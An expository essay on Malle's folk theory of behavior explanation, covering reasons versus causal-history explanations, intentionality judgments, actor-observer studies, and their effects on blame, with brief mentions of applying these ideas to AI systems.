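# Reasons and Background Causes in Everyday Explanations of Behavior, and What They Do to Blame for People and AI

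## Intentional action, explanation and blame in everyday judgment

The psychology of behavior explanation studies how ordinary people answer the question "why did she do that?" It is part of a wider field, usually called theory of mind or folk psychology, that studies how people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to one another. Since the 1990s the social psychologist Bertram Malle, working with Joshua Knobe, Sarah Nelson and others, has developed a theory that people explain intentional acts differently from other behavior. According to this theory, people can explain an intentional act by citing the agent's reasons or by citing what produced those reasons, such as upbringing, culture or temperament.

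The choice between explaining an act by reasons and explaining it by background causes matters most when someone has done harm. A lawyer who tells a jury about the defendant's childhood presumably expects this to change how the jurors see the crime. When an AI system does something harmful, people can similarly explain the act by what the system was trying to achieve or by how its developers trained it.

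Suppose a clerk destroys a file, and a colleague asks why. One answer is that she picked up the wrong folder by mistake and shredded it with the waste paper. Another is that she wanted to hide an error she had made. A third is that she learned the job in an office where nobody kept records.

### What people count as intentional

People easily judge that a clerk who destroyed a file because she slipped did not do it on purpose. In 1997 Malle and Knobe published a set of studies of what goes into such judgments, which Malle and Nelson later described for legal readers in *Judging Mens Rea* (2003). In the first study, participants rated 20 short descriptions of behavior from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half of them first read a definition of an intentional act as one that the person had a reason to do and chose to do. The definition had no effect on how well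 people agreed. Any two participants' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, and a single participant's ratings correlated at 0.80 with everyone else's, so people seem to have already shared a concept of intentional action. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study in two preregistered replications, with 46 and then 817 people. They too found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered.

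That agreement is a bit weaker than it sounds. When researchers asked people to say yes or no to whether each of the same 20 behaviors was intentional, 13 got a clear verdict. For each of the other seven, between 27 and 63 percent of people said yes. People had agreed that those seven were ambiguous, and an explanation can presumably change judgments most in such cases.

Malle and Knobe then asked 159 undergraduates what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Twenty offered only synonyms, such as "on purpose". The other definitions mostly mentioned an intention or decision to act (51 percent), a belief about the act or its consequences (39 percent), a desire for some outcome (27 percent), or awareness of the act while performing it (23 percent), but nobody listed all four.

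Skill affected people's judgments, although nobody had mentioned it either. In a pilot study, 141 students read about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly on his second. While 77 percent agreed that he wanted to hit it, only 16 percent said he hit it intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55 percent said that even the first hit was intentional. In a more careful experiment, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. When David wanted to see the movie and knew that tails meant going, 81 percent said he tried to make the coin land on tails, compared with 21 percent when he had only the desire and 31 percent when he had only the belief. But only 3 percent said he *made* it land on tails intentionally, unless the story also gave him a practiced ability to do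 it, in which case 76 percent did.

The five components have an order. A desire and a belief together lead to an intention, and people call the resulting act intentional only if the person also has the skill to do it and is aware of doing it. The clerk who hides her error has all five: she wants nobody to find the mistake, believes that nobody will find it without the file, decides to shred the file, can work a shredder, and knows what she is feeding into it. Suppose instead that she decides on Monday to shred the file on Tuesday, but on Monday evening shreds it by accident in a stack of old newspapers. She did not destroy the file intentionally, because she did not know she was shredding it.

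Malle and Nelson concede that, when they wrote, nobody had compared this model across cultures. They expected all cultures to have some concept of intentional action, but thought cultures might differ in the cut-off or in how much weight they give a component such as awareness.

### Three answers about the clerk

"She slipped" is a cause explanation. It explains unintentional behavior by what brought it about, with no decision in between, much as we would explain a burst pipe. "She wanted to hide an error" is a reason explanation. It cites a desire in light of which she decided to act. A reason explanation can also cite a belief.

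"She learned the job in an office where nobody kept records" is a causal-history explanation, and it is the odd one of the three. Whoever gives this answer does not deny that she meant to destroy the file. What the answer leaves out is what she had in mind. Maybe she thought the file was useless, or maybe she wanted the shelf space; her old office makes some such reason likely without supplying it. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, give the example of Kim, who did not vote because "her whole family is apolitical." Kim presumably did not reason from her family's apathy to staying home, and the clerk need not have given her old office a thought. (There is also a fourth kind of explanation in Malle's theory, which cites the skill or opportunity that let an act succeed. It answers the question how she managed it, which is rarely the one people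 ask about a shredded file.)

People tend to explain behavior with reasons when they see it as intentional and with causes when they don't. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, Malle (1997) had one group of students rate 20 behaviors for intentionality and another group explain them. The first group's ratings almost perfectly predicted whether the second group would cite causes or reasons (a correlation of 0.93). He then took two behaviors that could be seen as either intentional or unintentional, "Anne drove above the speed limit" and "Vince interrupted his mother," attached either a cause or a reason to each, and asked new participants how intentional the behavior was. They judged it intentional when it came with a reason and unintentional when it came with a cause. An explanation can therefore determine whether an undecided listener sees a behavior as intentional.

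### Why "person or situation" is the wrong cut

Attribution theory, the dominant approach in social psychology from the 1960s on, sorts explanations differently, by whether people locate the cause of a behavior in the person or in the situation. In Gilbert and Malone's example, people might explain a basketball player's missed free throw by his gracelessness or by poor lighting. This works well enough for a missed shot, which is unintentional, and Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, grants that the theory fits unintentional events fairly well. But he argues that the division rests on a misreading of Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book launched the field. Heider contrasted "personal" with "impersonal" causality. On Malle's account, he meant intentional and unintentional behavior, but later writers took him to mean causes inside and outside the person.

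At first sight the old division handles the clerk too. Her wish to hide an error is in her, and her old office is outside her. But that is luck. It takes only slightly different answers to fill all four boxes:

| | Mentions the person | Mentions the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | She wanted to hide an error | The auditors were coming |
| Causal history | She is a secretive person | Nobody kept records where she learned the job |

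Knobe and Malle make the same point in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* with the example of a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. Someone might explain that she did it "because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" or "because she is a tyrant." Both explanations cite something about Jessie, but only her thought about the window is something she could have acted on, since nobody decides to punish a child on the grounds that she herself is a tyrant.

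Wording can also change whether an explanation seems to be about the person or the situation. "She thought the auditors were coming" sounds like a fact about the clerk, while "the auditors were coming" sounds like a fact about her circumstances. Malle and colleagues treat such pairs as two wordings of one hypothesis about the agent's reasons. Her old office is also hard to classify, because it matters only because of how it shaped her habits. Malle and colleagues have to classify a similar explanation, that a man used heavy drugs because he grew up in a drug-dealing home, as an interaction of person and situation.

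Suppose an experimenter finds that people blame the clerk less when they hear a "situational" explanation. If the situational explanations included both the auditors and the old office, the experimenter can't tell whether the clerk's background or her reason reduced the blame.

### Five judgments that people run together

Once people have an explanation of what the clerk did, they can still ask several different questions about it:

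- Was the act intentional, that is, did she do it on purpose?
- Was it chosen, in the sense that she had a real alternative when she acted?
- Was it under her control, so that she could have prevented it or steered what happened?
- Was it wrong, as a breach of some norm?
- Is she to blame for it?

Whether someone acted intentionally, how much choice she had and how much blame she deserves are separate questions. Suppose a manager threatens to fire a clerk unless she shreds a file. She shreds it knowingly and deliberately, but she has much less of a choice. If she instead shredded it by mistake, she neither intended nor chose the outcome, yet she could have checked the folder first. Malle points out that people hold agents responsible even for unintentional outcomes when the agent could have prevented them and had a duty to do so. If the manager had falsely assured her that the office kept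 a copy, destroying the file may still have been wrong, but most of the blame would plausibly go to the manager.

"Chosen" is the most ambiguous of the five words. The definition that Malle and Knobe gave their participants included that the person "chose to do so," and when they sorted people's own definitions, they put both "deciding" and "choosing" under intention. This makes sense if choosing means making up one's mind. But "chosen" can also mean that the person could have done something else. The clerk under threat made up her mind even though she had almost no alternatives.

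There is evidence that people separate blame from intention in practice, though some of it is thin. In an English case from the 1970s, Mrs. Hyam poured gasoline into another woman's letter box and lit it, and the fire killed the woman's two daughters. Mrs. Hyam claimed that she had only wanted to frighten the mother into leaving town. Malle and Nelson report an unpublished honors thesis in which 20 groups of students discussed a version of the case, and 16 concluded that she had not killed the children intentionally. Malle and Nelson agree, but add that a jury might still find what she did highly blameworthy.

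A better-controlled experiment in the same article separates blame for an intention from blame for an act. Seventy-two students read about Joan Edmonds, who dislikes a new colleague and gleefully plans to phone him at home at six in the morning because she knows he hates it. In one version she makes the call. In the other she dials her mother's number, but a switchboard error connects her to the colleague, so he gets the same unwelcome call. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students' blame for calling him averaged 5.7 when she did it intentionally and 1.5 when it was an accident. Their blame for having *intended* to call him was nearly the same in both versions (5.3 and 4.9). A question about how much blame she deserves therefore needs to specify what she is being blamed for.

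The remaining distinction is between wrongness and blame. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), somebody who blames an agent must know the relevant norms, observe behavior that violates them, and infer the mental states behind the behavior. The norm and the behavior are enough to show that shredding the file broke the rules. An explanation can add information about the clerk's mental states, so it might well change how much people blame her even if they still think what she did was wrong.

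### The claim about background explanations

A causal-history explanation may make an act seem less intentional, and the agent less blameworthy, than a reason explanation does. This claim is somewhat plausible, since Malle reports that people prefer causal histories when they want to "dampen the appearance of the agent's deliberation and responsibility." But that finding concerns what speakers hope to achieve with these explanations, and they could be wrong about their effect on listeners.

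Knobe and Malle come closer to describing how explanations affect a listener, using an invented example. Someone says she cleaned her desk because her parents always made her keep things organized, because she is compulsively neat, or because she thought it would help her study. In their view, the last explanation, which gives her reason, makes her look free and in control, while the one about her parents threatens her sense of freedom the most. That seems intuitively right, but it concerns freedom and control, and nothing in it suggests that she cleaned the desk any less *on purpose*.

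The part of the claim about intention faces a problem, because a causal history is by definition an explanation of an intentional act. A listener who understands the remark about the clerk's old office in that way has no reason to think it less likely that the clerk meant to shred the file. She should think it less likely only if she hears the remark as a cause explanation, as though the old office had made the clerk shred the file unintentionally, or if she begins to doubt that the clerk made a decision because nobody has mentioned a reason. Either could happen, especially with an ambiguous act. Malle's experiment with the speeding driver and the interrupting son doesn't show whether either does, because he compared causes with reasons and did not test causal histories.

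Blame could fall without any of this, simply because the clerk seems to have had less choice or control. The Edmonds experiment shows that blame drops steeply when an act turns out to be an accident, but not that every drop in blame happens that way. Moral judgments may also influence judgments of intentionality. Burra and Knobe (2006) argue that people decide whether someone had an *intention* from her psychological states, but decide whether she acted *intentionally* partly from how good or bad the behavior was. If they are right, a sad story about the clerk's past might first make people judge her act less harshly, and only then lower their ratings of intentionality. If ratings of blame and intentionality both fell, an experimenter would still have to work out which change caused the other.

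The effect of citing a causal history also depends on which reason it replaces. Hiding an error is a bad motive. If the clerk had instead shredded the file to keep a client's address from a violent ex-husband, people would probably blame her less after hearing her reason than after hearing about her old office, and they would be no less sure that she did it on purpose. So an experiment that compares the old office only with the wish to hide an error, and measures only blame, cannot show whether the background reduced blame or the bad motive increased it.

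## How a reason differs from the history behind it

The same words can give a reason for one thing and a different kind of explanation for another. Malle and colleagues give the example of Anne, who studied all night "because she wanted to do well" and was later nervous about the results "because she wanted to do well." Her wish was her reason for studying because she had it in mind when she chose to study. The wish also made her nervous, but she didn't choose to be nervous and may not even have known why she was.

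The speaker assumes different things about Anne in the two cases. According to Malle and colleagues, anyone who gives a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it (they call this subjectivity) and that acting on it made sense from her point of view (rationality). Someone who gives a causal history doesn't have to assume either.

### If Anne did not know

*Conceptual structure and social functions of behavior explanations* (Malle, Knobe, O'Laughlin and colleagues, 2000) showed that a reason explanation becomes meaningless when the speaker denies that the agent was aware of the reason. For example, it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben for dinner because he had helped her paint her room, but that she did not know he had helped.

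Ben's help last weekend can affect whom Anne invites to dinner only if something connects the two. The obvious connection is in her mind: she knows that he helped, she wants to thank him, and she thinks a dinner would be a good way to do it. "He had helped her paint" is shorthand for the first of these thoughts. Once the speaker adds that Anne never had that thought, the listener has no idea how Ben's help could have led to an invitation.

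A listener can make sense of the sentence only by giving it another meaning. Perhaps Ben was still standing in the hallway when Anne came home, and she asked him to stay because she wanted company, without wondering what he was doing there. In that case his help does explain the invitation, but as a causal history, because it explains how she came to want his company.

A causal history explanation still makes sense if the person was unaware of the cause. For example, one can say, "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, though she has no idea that she's lazy." One can also say that a clerk shredded a file because of the office where she learned the job, even if she has not thought about that office in years.

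Subjectivity requires awareness, but the agent can be wrong. If Ben's brother did the painting and Anne mixed them up, she still invited Ben because she *thought* he had helped.

### From wanting to intending

The rationality assumption concerns how a reason leads to an act. Malle and colleagues illustrate it with a woman who goes running to get in better shape. Her reasoning has three steps, where O stands for an outcome and A for an action:

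- The agent wants O (here, to be fitter).
- She believes that doing A (here, running) will bring about O.
- So she forms the intention to do A.

Philosophers call this practical reasoning and have studied it since Aristotle. People rarely state every part of it. If we hear that Ian has been working so much because he wants a promotion, we assume he thinks long hours will get him one. If we hear that he thinks long hours will get him a promotion, we assume he wants it.

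A causal history does not fit the schema. Kim's laziness may well have made staying home attractive to her, but it did so as a cause, and the link need not be rational. Malle and colleagues mention outdated cultural conventions, mindless habits and unconscious motives as such background factors.

They give reasons and causal histories for three behaviors, which people had reliably told apart in an earlier study by Malle:

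| Behavior | Reasons | Causal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Kim chose not to vote | She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy; she didn't want to support the system | She doesn't realize that every vote counts; she is lazy |
| Ian, by choice, worked 14 hours a day last month | To make more money; a project was due | That's the cultural norm there; he is driven to achieve |
| Brian used heavy drugs at a party | He was curious what it would feel like; he thought it would be cool | A bunch of others used them; he grew up in a drug-dealing home |

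The entry about Kim not realizing that every vote counts belongs to the history, even though it describes her state of mind. She can't have acted in light of a fact she didn't realize, but her ignorance of it allowed her other reasons to determine what she did.

Other entries could change columns. "A bunch of others used them" is a causal history if being around those people made Brian less inhibited without his thinking about it. If he saw that everybody else was fine and concluded that the drugs were safe, the same words give his reason. Likewise, the norm would be part of Ian's reason if he noticed it and worked late because he didn't want to stand out. The wording in the table does not settle which it was, so readers and researchers have to guess what Brian and Ian were thinking.

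### Coding free answers

To study everyday explanations, researchers let people answer "why?" in their own words and have trained coders classify the answers. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) gives coders a short decision tree. They first ask whether the explainer sees the behavior as intentional. If not, the answer is a cause explanation. If so, they ask whether the answer explains why the agent formed the intention or only how she managed to carry it out. "Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee" explains only how she managed it. For the remaining answers, coders ask whether the agent had the content of the explanation in mind when she formed the intention. The explanation is a reason if she did and a causal history if she didn't.

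In the first step, coders go by the explainer's view rather than their own. If a coder thinks Anne snubbed her aunt on purpose, but the explainer evidently thinks it was an oversight, the coder classifies the answer as a cause explanation.

Coders can also try rephrasing the answer with the words "and that was her reason for choosing to." If Anne ignored Greg's argument because she knew she was right, coders can call this knowledge her reason for choosing to ignore it, though the wording is clumsy. The rephrasing doesn't work if Anne had a stomach ache because she ate too many cherries, since she didn't choose to have a stomach ache.

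Each answer then gets a three-digit code. The first digit records the kind of explanation and, for reasons, whether the speaker used a verb such as "wanted" or "thought." The other digits record details such as whether the answer mentions the agent, another person or the situation, so researchers can also score the same answers by the older person–situation division. For reasons, the code also separates desires, beliefs and what Malle calls valuings, such as liking the music. A valuing can't be fulfilled, as a desire can, or be true or false, as a belief can.

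### Where coders have to guess

Among the difficult cases, traits are the easiest to classify. Jarron gives in to somebody in an argument because "he is good-natured." He was not thinking about his good nature and may not know about it, so Malle codes the trait as a causal history. Speakers can also combine a trait with a reason, as in "Anne invited Ben because she is outgoing and wanted to talk to him," and then coders record both. But a trait word can also be part of a reason. If someone sets two alarms because she knows she is lazy, her laziness is part of what she reasoned about, so the explanation gives her reason.

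Whether a mood or feeling counts as a reason or a causal history depends more on the details. If Anne refuses a salesman's offer because she is in a bad mood, the mood is a causal history, since it presumably made her want to get rid of him. "She was angry" is also a causal history when it explains an intentional act, but "she was angry *at him*" usually counts as a reason, because the anger now has an object that she could take into account. Hunger can be either. If Anne was hungry and stole a pound of peaches, she probably wanted to eat them, and the hunger counts as a reason because it stands for that desire. If she was hungry and invited Ben to lunch, the hunger doesn't explain why she invited *him*, so Malle codes it as a causal history.

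The oddest case in this group is the explanation that someone ate all the chocolate because "he couldn't control himself." Malle codes this as a causal history too, if the speaker sees the eating as intentional. On this scheme, a speaker can deny that a person had control and still treat what he did as intentional. That fits common sense, since the man reached for each piece knowing what it was and wanting it.

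Malle's instructions for coding unconscious motives are inconsistent. In one example, Anne applauds "because other people did so." If she wasn't aware of applauding for that reason, Malle assumes she clapped automatically, and he tells coders to treat unconscious "reasons" as causes. Elsewhere he tells them to code unconscious desires and beliefs as causal histories, and gives the example of a woman who pushes people away because she doesn't want to look vulnerable. One can reconcile the two rules by asking whether the agent had any conscious reason. The woman may have told herself that she was busy, in which case she acted intentionally and her fear is part of the causal history of her reason. If Anne had no reason for clapping, she didn't clap intentionally. But coders often can't tell this from a one-line answer, and their guess determines whether they record the behavior as intentional.

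Her case also shows that one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. Pushing people away is a sensible way to avoid looking vulnerable, so her motive fits the schema of practical reasoning, but she is not aware of it. The reverse is true when Ben interrupts his mother because he is thinking about other things. He is aware of his thoughts, but they give him no grounds for interrupting her. If he were thinking about leaving and wanted to let her know, he would have a reason.

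People often state a belief without saying "she thought." Malle codes "I applauded because the show was good" as a belief, using the rule of thumb that the content was probably in the speaker's thoughts when he decided to clap. By the same rule, "because it was too high" is a belief about the salesman's offer when it explains why Anne refused it. But Malle codes "Anne invited Sue to lunch because it was sunny" as a causal history, presumably because sunshine more often puts people in the mood for company than enters into their deliberations. "Nothing better to do" is a reason when it explains why a man takes the train to Philadelphia because his little town is dull, but a causal history when it explains why people vandalize a gym.

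Ignorance can be a reason when the person is aware of it and acts on it, as when someone says nothing because he knows he doesn't know the answer. Anne, by contrast, sleeps until ten because she didn't realize that the exam was in the morning. She is unaware of her ignorance, so Malle codes it as a causal history.

### An intentional act with its reason left out

Malle codes traits, moods and upbringing with the same second and third digits whether they explain an intentional act or an unintentional behavior. Only the first digit changes, to mark them as a causal history or a cause. Nervousness that makes Anne grind her teeth is a cause, while a bad mood that makes her turn down a salesman is a causal history. Malle requires a causal history to have "some reason on which the action is based," whether or not the speaker mentions it. His example "Anne was very polite to the guests because she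 was taught to" therefore implies that Anne had some reason to be polite. This example is probably the closest human counterpart to explaining an AI system's action by its training.

A causal history therefore does not itself imply that the act was unintentional. But coders put an explanation in this category only after deciding that the speaker sees the act as intentional, so a count of coded answers can't include a causal history of an unintentional behavior. Listeners have no coding manual, so when they hear "because she was in a bad mood," they have to work out from the rest of the sentence whether she decided anything. Malle and colleagues' examples make this easy by stating that Kim "chose" not to vote and that Ian worked long hours "by choice," but everyday explanations often omit such words.

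### One chain or two kinds

In *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, Böhm and Pfister (2015) drop the distinction between reasons and causal histories and propose that people sort both behaviors and explanations into seven categories: goals, dispositions, temporary states, intentional actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, and attributes of whatever the behavior is directed at (such as the difficulty of an exam). People then follow rules about which category can cause which. Goals cause actions, temporary states or higher goals cause goals, and dispositions, events or attributes cause temporary states. For example, Matthew carries an old lady's bag because he wants to help her, he wants to help because he feels sorry for her, and he feels sorry for her because he is a helpful person. On this account, his helpfulness is the same kind of cause as his goal, but further back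 in the chain.

Böhm and Pfister presume that anyone who explains Matthew's act by his helpfulness implies the steps in between, including that he wanted to help. So they too would expect a background explanation to leave the agent's goal in place.

In Böhm and Pfister's first experiment, 50 psychology students each gave one explanation for each of 20 behaviors, and raters could place 91 percent of the answers in the seven categories. Most of the goal explanations, 28 of 39, were for actions. But of the 184 classified explanations of actions, 60 cited a temporary state and only 28 cited a goal. Böhm and Pfister's conclusion that people explained actions mainly by goals is therefore true only in the sense that people rarely cited goals for anything else.

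Malle would probably reply that "temporary state" combines things that people distinguish. Böhm and Pfister group beliefs with emotions and bodily states, so "he thought she might fall" and "he was in a good mood" would count as the same kind of explanation, although Matthew could have acted on the thought but not on the mood. Some of the 34 explanations that cited an attribute may also imply beliefs, as "the bag was heavy" would. The low number of goal explanations therefore doesn't show that people neglected Matthew's reasons. On a scale from 0 to 4, the students also rated the actions only 2.24 for intentionality, though 3.55 for controllability. Some students may have been explaining acts they didn't see as clearly intentional, and Malle's coders would have checked for intentionality first.

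A second experiment tested the chain more directly. Twenty-two students saw a behavior on a screen and had ten seconds to think of an explanation of a given type. On average, they came up with 0.64 explanations out of a possible three when the model contained no path from that type to the behavior, and 2.05 when it contained a direct link. Böhm and Pfister had expected the number to fall as the path got longer, but with three steps it rose to 2.38, and the students were no slower. Böhm and Pfister suggest that a goal may seem too obvious to mention. The results are decent evidence that people know which sorts of things can explain which, but Malle's theory also implies that.

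If a goal and a disposition are just causes at different distances in the chain, it is also unclear why denying Anne's awareness should ruin an explanation of her invitation that cites Ben's help but not one that cites her friendliness. Böhm and Pfister could add that people must be aware of what they act on, but that would bring back the subjectivity assumption.

### Whether beliefs are causes at all

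Both theories assume that people think of beliefs as inner causes of behavior. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, disputes this, using a distinction from the philosopher Ned Hall between dependence and production. One event depends on a second if it would not have happened without the second, and produces the second if it helps to bring it about. For example, Patrick walks to the fridge because he believes there is a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, inside. Curry accepts that people think Patrick would not have gone without that belief, but argues that there is no evidence that they think of the belief as part of an inner mechanism that set his legs in motion.

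Curry prefers the view of Gilbert Ryle, who held in 1949 that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true. We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, or because it was brittle. On Ryle's view, explaining an act by a belief is like mentioning the brittleness. We are describing what sort of person Patrick is, and saying that such a person would fetch the bottle.

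The best-known argument against Ryle comes from Donald Davidson. Patrick believes that Soylent is filling and that it is delicious, and either belief would make sense of his walk to the fridge. But if he went because he was hungry, only the first was his reason. Davidson thought that his reason must be the belief that caused him to go. Curry answers that the two beliefs explain different acts, walking to the fridge hungrily and walking there gluttonously, so a full enough description of the act shows which belief was his reason.

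This answer is a little hasty, because it seems an observer would need to know which belief motivated Patrick before she could tell that he was walking hungrily.

Curry's experimental evidence comes from Tania Lombrozo. When people judged what had caused an accidental effect, they considered both whether the effect depended on the cause and whether something passed from one to the other. When the agents acted intentionally, they considered only dependence. But Lombrozo's participants judged whether an *agent* had caused an effect in the world, and they might still think that the agent's belief produced her decision.

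Malle wrote in 2011 that people consider reasons "causally generative," and Curry is right that Malle supported this by citing Davidson, not with data. Malle would probably reply that he means "cause" broadly, as anything that generates a behavior, and that people who ask why someone acted want to know what brought the decision about. He could also give up the claim that reasons produce behavior without losing much. Subjectivity and rationality don't depend on it, and a follower of Ryle can also explain the painting example by saying that if Anne doesn't know that Ben helped, she isn't disposed to act as if he had.

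The disagreement matters more for things that an agent takes for granted. Malle codes "Anne invited Ben for lunch because they are good friends" as a causal history, since Anne knows that they are friends but probably did not think about it when she decided. On Ryle's view, she can believe it without thinking about it at that moment, so it could well be her reason. Similarly, the clerk may have left her old office with the settled belief that old files are clutter. If she shredded the file without thinking about that belief, Malle's coders would probably code it as causal history, while Curry could count it as the reason she acted on.

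## When people cite background history instead of reasons

If somebody asks the clerk why she shredded the file, she will probably give a reason, but a colleague may mention her old office instead. According to Malle and colleagues, people's explanations depend partly on what they know about the agent's reasons and partly on how they want the agent to look.

### What the clerk knows and her colleague doesn't

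Knobe and Malle distinguish between knowing about the agent's situation, her traits and her reasons. The clerk knows only slightly more about her situation than her colleague does, since he works in the same office. She may have no advantage in judging her own traits, because people who know us well sometimes judge them more accurately than we do. But she knows, or thinks she knows, why she decided to shred the file, and he has to guess. If he has no good guess, he can still mention her old office, so he may cite her background simply because it's the only explanation he has, whatever he thinks of her.

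This prediction differs from the older, more famous one that Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett made in 1972, which was that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their dispositions. In their example, someone flies into a rage at an insult. An observer concludes that she is irritable, but she knows that the insult was the last of many. Textbooks still described this difference as well established when Malle pooled 173 studies of it in 2006. He found an average difference of between -0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

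The two predictions differ for explanations like "she yelled at him because he broke the window" and "she yelled at him because it was so hot outside." Both mention the situation, so Jones and Nisbett would expect the woman who yelled to favor both. Malle and colleagues would expect her to mention the broken window, which was her reason for yelling, and would expect an observer to be more likely than she is to mention the heat.

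### Six studies of actors and observers

Malle and colleagues tested both predictions in six studies with undergraduates, who explained behavior in their own words. The table gives the average number of reasons and causal histories per intentional behavior. The last column shows how much actors and observers differed in their balance of the two, in standard deviations (d).

| Study | What people explained | Actors: reasons / histories | Observers: reasons / histories | d |
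|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behavior they remembered having tried to explain | 1.31 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 1.14 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Kinds of behavior that the researchers chose | 1.27 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Behavior that came up in conversation | 1.23 / 0.21 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Surprising or puzzling actions | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 5 | Events in a personal conflict | 1.82 / 0.36 | 1.46 / 0.62 | 0.57 |
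| 6 | Events in a personal story | 1.79 / 0.58 | 1.04 / 0.93 | 1.03 |

(The observers in the last three rows are strangers to the actor, and the last row leaves out participants who received a special instruction, to which we will come.)

In Study 1, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain their own behavior and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. A weakness is that the students chose the behaviors themselves. The acts of our own that we remember explaining may be the kind that have obvious reasons.

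Study 2 therefore gave 221 students a fixed set of behaviors, such as telling a lie, insulting someone behind their back or going out of one's way to help a friend. Each student recalled a time when they or someone else had done one of these things, and explained the behavior. The difference between actors' and observers' explanations was nearly as large as before.

In Study 3, the researchers took explanations from conversations instead of asking for them. They recorded 76 students talking in pairs, for about eight minutes at a time, about something that had upset or confused one of them. They then found explanations by searching the recordings for answers to "why" questions and for words such as "because" and "so that." Again, actors gave relatively more reasons, and it made no difference whether they were talking to a friend or a stranger.

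Malle and colleagues combined the six studies with three more from their laboratory. The nine studies covered more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations. The average difference in the use of reasons and causal histories was 0.69 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.81, and the results varied no more between studies than expected by chance. The older prediction had little support, as the average differences in mentioning the person or the situation were between -0.08 and 0.10. Observers did not particularly favor personality traits either, and traits made up only 5 percent of all explanations.

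The effect is fairly large and consistent, at least in one laboratory's studies of North American students. Malle and colleagues mention that it might differ in cultures where people think of members of their own group much as they think of themselves.

Observers cite causal histories more often than actors do, but in four of the six studies they still gave more reasons than causal histories. The colleague who mentions the old office is therefore not necessarily explaining the behavior as most observers would.

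### Knowing someone well doesn't help

In Study 4, Malle and colleagues asked some students to explain a puzzling action by a stranger and others to explain an action by someone they knew well. The two groups hardly differed in their balance of reasons and background history (d = 0.08). If people cited background because they didn't know the agent's reasons, the students who knew the agent well should have cited it less. Among students explaining a stranger's action, those who had seen it and those who had only heard about it also hardly differed (d = 0.08).

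But the students had again picked the actions, presumably ones they could explain. In the stricter Study 5, fifty students were recorded describing a conflict with a partner, friend or parent, and an experimenter chose eight to ten events from each recording for them to explain. Other students, who knew neither person, listened to the recording and explained the same events. When the first group explained what the other person had done, they gave 1.45 reasons and 0.62 causal histories per intentional behavior, while the strangers gave 1.47 and 0.59.

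Malle and colleagues suggest that as we get to know someone, we learn about her background as well as her reasons. The clerk's best friend can guess better than a stranger what she was thinking, but he has also heard all about her old office, so he can offer more of both kinds of explanation. This is plausible, though Malle and colleagues thought of it after seeing the results. The strangers had also just heard one side's account of the conflict, which must have told them a good deal.

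If general knowledge of the person doesn't matter, the clerk's advantage has to come from something more specific, probably her memory of what she was considering when she decided. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested this. Their counts also can't show whether actors remember correctly. If the clerk forgot why she shredded the file and invented a sensible reason when asked, a coder would still count it as a reason.

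### Making somebody look good

The other influence is the impression the explainer wants to give. Reasons make an agent look freer and more in control than background causes do. Malle and colleagues expected people to care more about their own image than about a stranger's, and so to give more reasons for their own acts.

In Study 6, students told a story from their own lives, and an experimenter chose up to six behaviors from it to ask about. Another student, the observer, then listened to the recording and answered the same questions about the storyteller. In 14 of the 29 pairs, the storyteller was also told to make the research assistant who asked the questions see him "in as positive a light as possible," without having to lie, and the observer was told "to create a positive impression of this person." The assistant did not know which pairs had received these instructions.

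Observers told to make the storyteller look good gave 1.81 reasons and 0.83 causal histories per intentional behavior, compared with 1.04 and 0.93 for observers without that instruction. The instructed observers gave about as many reasons as ordinary storytellers did. They were strangers with no special information, so it seems that observers can usually come up with reasons but don't make the effort. Their wording supports this, because they were guessing at what the storyteller had been thinking. They hedged 18 of their explanations with phrases like "I guess" or "maybe," and 13 of those were reasons, compared with 4 of 11 among the other observers.

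This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two groups of observers comes from only 29 people and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p was about 0.06). The instruction also made people give more explanations overall, 2.2 per behavior instead of 1.5, so they may have given more reasons partly because they said more. Saying more can't account for the whole increase, because reasons also made up a larger share of the two kinds of explanation combined, about 69 percent instead of 53.

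The storytellers fit the theory less well. When they tried to make themselves look good, their reasons rose only from 1.79 to 1.96 and their causal histories from 0.58 to 0.87, and neither the reasons nor the balance between the two changed reliably. Malle and colleagues suggest that the storytellers may already have been giving as many reasons as they could without sounding odd. Another possibility is that people give reasons for their own acts mainly because they remember what those reasons were. Malle and colleagues' claim that the difference between actors and observers is "driven primarily by motivational factors" relies heavily on a small experiment.

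*Conceptual structure and social functions of behavior explanations* reports an earlier experiment in which people explained their own behavior while trying to appear rational to an audience. They gave an average of 1.1 beliefs and 0.4 desires, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 when they had no such goal. They gave more reasons overall, but only beliefs increased. A belief shows that the agent thought about her options, while a desire mostly shows that she lacked something.

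But looking rational is not always the best way to look good. If the clerk shredded the file to hide an error, a friend who wants people to think well of her might talk about her old office instead. Study 6 included both good and bad behavior, but its main results don't separate the two, so we can't tell whether the storytellers' extra causal histories were excuses for the bad behavior.

### What listeners hear in the wording

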